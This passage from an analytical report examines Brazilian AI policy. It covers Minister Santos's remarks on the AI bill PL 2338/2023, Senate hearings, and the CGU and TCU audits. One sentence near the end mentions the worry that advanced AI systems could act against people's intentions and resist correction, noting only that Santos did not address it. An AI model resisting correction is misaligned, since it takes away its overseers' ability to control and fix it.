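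These gaps will matter more as the systems take on more tasks. Dweck said that two services were ready to launch that would let citizens change government records by talking to an AI system. An error could then alter someone's registration or application, not just misinform them. She said the government's chat services had been trained to work "without any error" but gave no accuracy figures, so there is little reason to believe the claim.

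News of an audit by the Comptroller General's Office (CGU), the government's internal auditor, broke the day after Dweck's speech. Nogueira (2026) reported in *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial* that the auditors found the rules on AI weak and fragmented across public bodies, and called for mandatory rules and transparency. The Digital Government Secretariat replied that it was already preparing a unified policy. Auditors usually show their findings to the bodies concerned before publication, so Dweck may have known about the criticism when she made her promise.

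The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the government on behalf of Congress, was also pressing for common rules. Earlier that month it called the three branches of government to a meeting in Brasília. Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026) reported that the expected result was a national commitment on ethical limits and data protection. Such a commitment could align the courts, Congress and the executive, but it would be weaker than the mandatory rules the CGU wants.

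The CGU then wrote binding rules for itself in an ordinance of 2 December 2026. The ordinance requires effective human supervision, with closer review where the risks are greater, and keeps officials personally responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI. Systems already in use or in development have 180 days to comply, according to *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026). The ordinance settles for the CGU a question that Dweck had left open for the rest of the federal government.

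## What have Santos and her ministry said about regulating AI?

Santos has argued that Brazil needs a law on AI, provided it does not limit creativity and innovation. She made this case most fully in an interview and a Senate hearing in August and September 2024, about three months before the Senate passed PL 2338/2023. She spoke mostly about the harm AI can do and said very little about the duties the bill would impose.

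### Before the hearing

By April 2024 Santos had defended AI regulation before the Senate's science committee, according to a photo caption in Correio Braziliense's *Regulação caminha a passos lentos* (2024). The article does not quote her on the subject. It reports that in March she said her ministry was reviewing the 2021 Brazilian AI Strategy, and that Lula promised AI regulation for a national conference in June. The conference took place at the end of July, and Lula received the PBIA there, which is a spending plan.

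Santos gave her most direct answer about the bill on 2 August 2024, days after the plan's launch, on a programme made by Correio Braziliense and TV Brasília. The interviewers asked how the discussion between Congress and the executive on the AI law was going. According to the newspaper's report the next day (Correio Braziliense, 2024), Santos replied that her ministry was providing technical input, while the core of the government coordinated the politics. She said that the institutions were well aligned and that Congress was discussing the bill in line with the government's guidelines.

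This was optimistic, because Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, belonged to Bolsonaro's party and the Senate's AI committee had postponed its vote three weeks earlier. Still, it was the closest she came to endorsing the bill in the interview or the hearing. She may have avoided discussing specific clauses because, by her account, other ministers were negotiating the bill, and saying which clauses she would keep could have made their job harder.

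She added that the government firmly believed AI needed regulation because it can threaten individuals. Her examples were AI products that ignore copyright and do not name their sources, risks to privacy, and fake news made with increasingly sophisticated tools. The bill would require developers to pay for the copyrighted works they use, but she did not say whether she agreed with this requirement.

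### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 4 September 2024 Santos spent an hour and a half with the Senate's science committee, which had invited her to discuss the new AI plan and a programme for broadband and digital training. Another committee was handling the AI bill. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), shows that she began her presentation with industrial policy and semiconductors and discussed regulation only late in it.

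Santos called regulation "fundamental". She said that AI could hurt individuals and that its misuse could damage democracy, citing Argentina's elections. Brazil therefore had to make rules, she said, "provided that this does not limit creativity and innovation". She also counted inequality and the technological backwardness of countries among AI's threats. Backwardness is a reason to spend money on AI quickly, so the threats she listed support speed as well as caution.

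Senator Izalci Lucas, who had requested the part of the hearing on the AI plan, was wary of regulation. He complained that in Brazil lawyers are always the ones who start regulating, a criticism of the commission of jurists behind the bill. He also said people wanted to regulate a technology they barely understood. He thought Brazil already had too many laws covering these matters and that a new one could stifle innovation from the outset.

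Teresa Leitão, a senator from Lula's party, replied that precaution is different from prejudice. In her last campaign, someone used AI to imitate her voice saying something she never said. She went to court and lost because the rules did not cover artificial copies of a voice. Her case is a good argument against the claim that existing laws are enough, but a weaker one for this bill. Correio Braziliense had reported in April that the Superior Electoral Court had already banned audio and video deepfakes for that year's municipal elections, without waiting for an AI law.

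Santos answered the critics mainly in her replies to questions from the public. When someone asked how regulation would prevent false news, she said this was its purpose. She wanted the law to hold platforms such as Facebook responsible, and she wanted the laws that govern offline life to apply online too. When asked about AI-generated child pornography, she said that nobody should treat it as normal and that regulation had to protect people.

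She then discussed Starlink, a satellite internet service controlled by Elon Musk, who also controls the social network X. Days earlier, Starlink had at first refused to follow a Supreme Court order requiring internet providers to block X. Santos called this a matter of national sovereignty and rejected a world without rules in which five global owners decide what reaches people's feeds.

These are arguments for regulating social networks, which many politicians linked to AI in 2024. In April Arthur Lira, then Speaker of the Chamber, dropped a bill on fake news and suggested that Congress could deal with social networks together with AI. The Senate's deal in December kept the two subjects separate, so the bill it passed does less about the harm Santos stressed most than the version under discussion when she spoke would have done.

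Some of her answers had little to do with the bill. When asked whether Brazil would get a state body for AI like Anvisa, the health regulator, Santos described how the AI plan would be run, with the presidency and a group of ministers at the top and not necessarily an agency. She did not mention the ANPD or any other body that might enforce the bill. The arrangement she described resembles the council of ministers that the government later proposed in PL 6237/2025, but her answer is poor evidence that she wanted one, since she was talking about who would run a spending programme.

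Asked about privacy, Santos said programmers would write algorithms that recognise certain words and so keep personal data private. Software can do some of this, but it does not give people a right to complain when it fails.

Santos was more definite about who should hold the data. When Izalci asked how the government would reconcile control over national data with the efficiency of the big commercial cloud services, she answered that the plan had R$1 billion for a "sovereign cloud" run by Dataprev and Serpro, two state technology companies, because foreign firms covet Brazil's health, farming and tax records. She did not say how the state cloud would match the commercial ones on cost or scale. Keeping data in Brazil also does not stop a Brazilian agency from misusing it, which the bill is partly meant to prevent.

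### After the Senate vote

On 22 October 2025 Luis Fernandes, then acting minister, gave the same committee much the same account of the ministry's role as Santos had (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). He said the plan does not define any rules because that subject is before Congress, so the ministry had only identified technical support it could offer. He added that the ministry was waiting for Congress to approve the bill, then in the Chamber, before expanding this support.

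Waiting for the bill's final text makes sense for work that depends on it, such as training officials to check the bill's impact assessments, but less so for research on how to audit algorithms, which the plan also promises and regulators would need from the start. Funding for companies could proceed without the final text. Fernandes reported R$5.7 billion in credit for business AI projects, R$4.5 billion of it from the innovation agency Finep and the rest from the national development bank.

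Santos spoke about investment at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026), an agency story based on a statement from the Brazilian presidency, quotes her on the R$23 billion plan and its goal of promoting "the development, availability and use" of AI to address national challenges. It does not quote her on the bill. The foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, was the one who raised governance, calling for global rules.

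Her sentence in New Delhi is close to the opening of the plan's official aim. Santos gave the full aim in *Audiência Pública*, the slides for her 2024 hearing. It also includes security, individual and collective rights, social inclusion, democracy, information integrity and the protection of workers, alongside sovereignty and economic development. The agency may have shortened her New Delhi remarks, so the omission is weak evidence of her priorities.

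### Innovation and rights in the ministry's argument

The official aim does not rank these goals, and neither did Santos. At the hearing she said that regulation is acceptable as long as it does not limit innovation. She also said that innovation needs freedom, but only as long as the technology is not invasive and people's fundamental rights and democracy are safe. These two positions can easily conflict. For example, a duty to test a product before selling it delays the product, so the first position would reject the duty even when it protects a right, which the second would require keeping.

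The second reading is probably closer to what she meant. She spent much longer on the harms than on the burdens, and any law of the kind she called fundamental would have to slow some companies down. But she gave no example of a burden she would consider too heavy, so a company could not tell from her words whether she would accept, for instance, an impact assessment for hiring software.

Santos gave the senators two examples of good uses of AI. She said the government would use attendance data to find students who may drop out, as almost 500,000 secondary students do each year. It would also match the register of poor families with Labour Ministry data to help people who receive Bolsa Família, the main cash benefit, find jobs.

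The first system would probably count as high-risk under the bill because it monitors students, and it would then need an impact assessment. The job-matching system could also be high-risk if officials used it to decide who keeps the benefit. Santos mentioned none of this and presented both projects only as benefits for the public.

She also said the plan's title, "AI for the Good of All", was partly meant to overcome resistance to AI, and Fernandes made a similar point in 2025 about showing people its benefits early. Better services may well reassure many people, but someone who fears losing a benefit because of a computer error needs a way to contest the decision, which the bill would provide.

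In the printed interview and the hearing, Santos took no position on any specific clause, such as the exceptions for police facial recognition, the size of the fines or the liability rules. She also did not discuss loss of control, the worry that advanced AI systems could act against people's intentions and resist correction.

Her description of the technology gives little reason for that worry. She told the senators that AI stores and organises data and offers solutions, and that the judgement of the doctor or lawyer who uses it remains decisive. She also said it would not replace people, because its data are the work of human beings. That does not follow, since a machine trained on people's work may become able to do that work. Her account also assumes that a person makes the final decision. This is less certain with systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as the services Dweck announced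 in November 2026 that would change government records during a conversation.

### How others in the government put it

Marina Pita, a director in the presidency's communications secretariat, was more specific about the bill after the Senate vote. In her slides for the Chamber, *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, she praised the Senate for listening to many groups and called its text more flexible and designed for Brazilian conditions. She argued that the bill encourages innovation, partly through lighter treatment of small companies, whereas Santos had treated innovation as something the law must avoid damaging.

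Dweck put more weight on human control. Opening a conference on innovation in government on 10 November 2026, she said that technology should be "regulated and totally subordinated to human decisions" (Rodrigues, 2026, *Dweck defende regulação tecnológica e papel indutor do Estado*). In the remarks Rodrigues quotes, she does not warn that rules might obstruct innovation. An Agência Brasil story that Rodrigues links to reported in May that Dario Durigan of the Finance Ministry expected AI regulation to be flexible and to have levels of risk, which fairly describes the bill's approach.

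Santos's formula is common in Brasília. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported in August that experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without impeding innovation. Almost everyone in the debate could agree to that, but they disagree about how much cost and delay count as impeding innovation.

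### Would regulation slow innovation?

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) shared Izalci's worry, finding in its ruling 616/2024 that the AI bills in Congress could put the goals of the Brazilian AI Strategy at risk. Minutes of the Senate AI committee working on the bill, published by Senado Federal, record the ruling's receipt at a meeting about a preliminary report on ten AI bills.

The court's finding deserves some weight, because checking whether one public policy undermines another is part of an auditor's job. But it was a forecast, since Brazil had no general AI law whose effects the auditors could measure. It is also dated. Santos's ministry began reviewing the strategy in early 2024 and then produced the much larger PBIA. The court also examined bills that predate the Senate's final text, which imposes lighter obligations on companies.

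Data Privacy Brasil, which campaigned for the bill, argues that regulation will not hold back innovation. It also says a risk-based approach can favour small firms, presumably because harmless products would carry few duties. That argument is based on the bill's design and is as much a forecast as the court's.

The effect would probably vary widely by product. The bill would barely affect a start-up that sells software for sorting invoices. A start-up whose only product diagnoses disease from X-rays would probably be in the high-risk category, however small it was. It would have to pay for tests, records and an impact assessment before its first sale, and its costs would depend on how much the lighter treatment that Pita praised saved it in practice.
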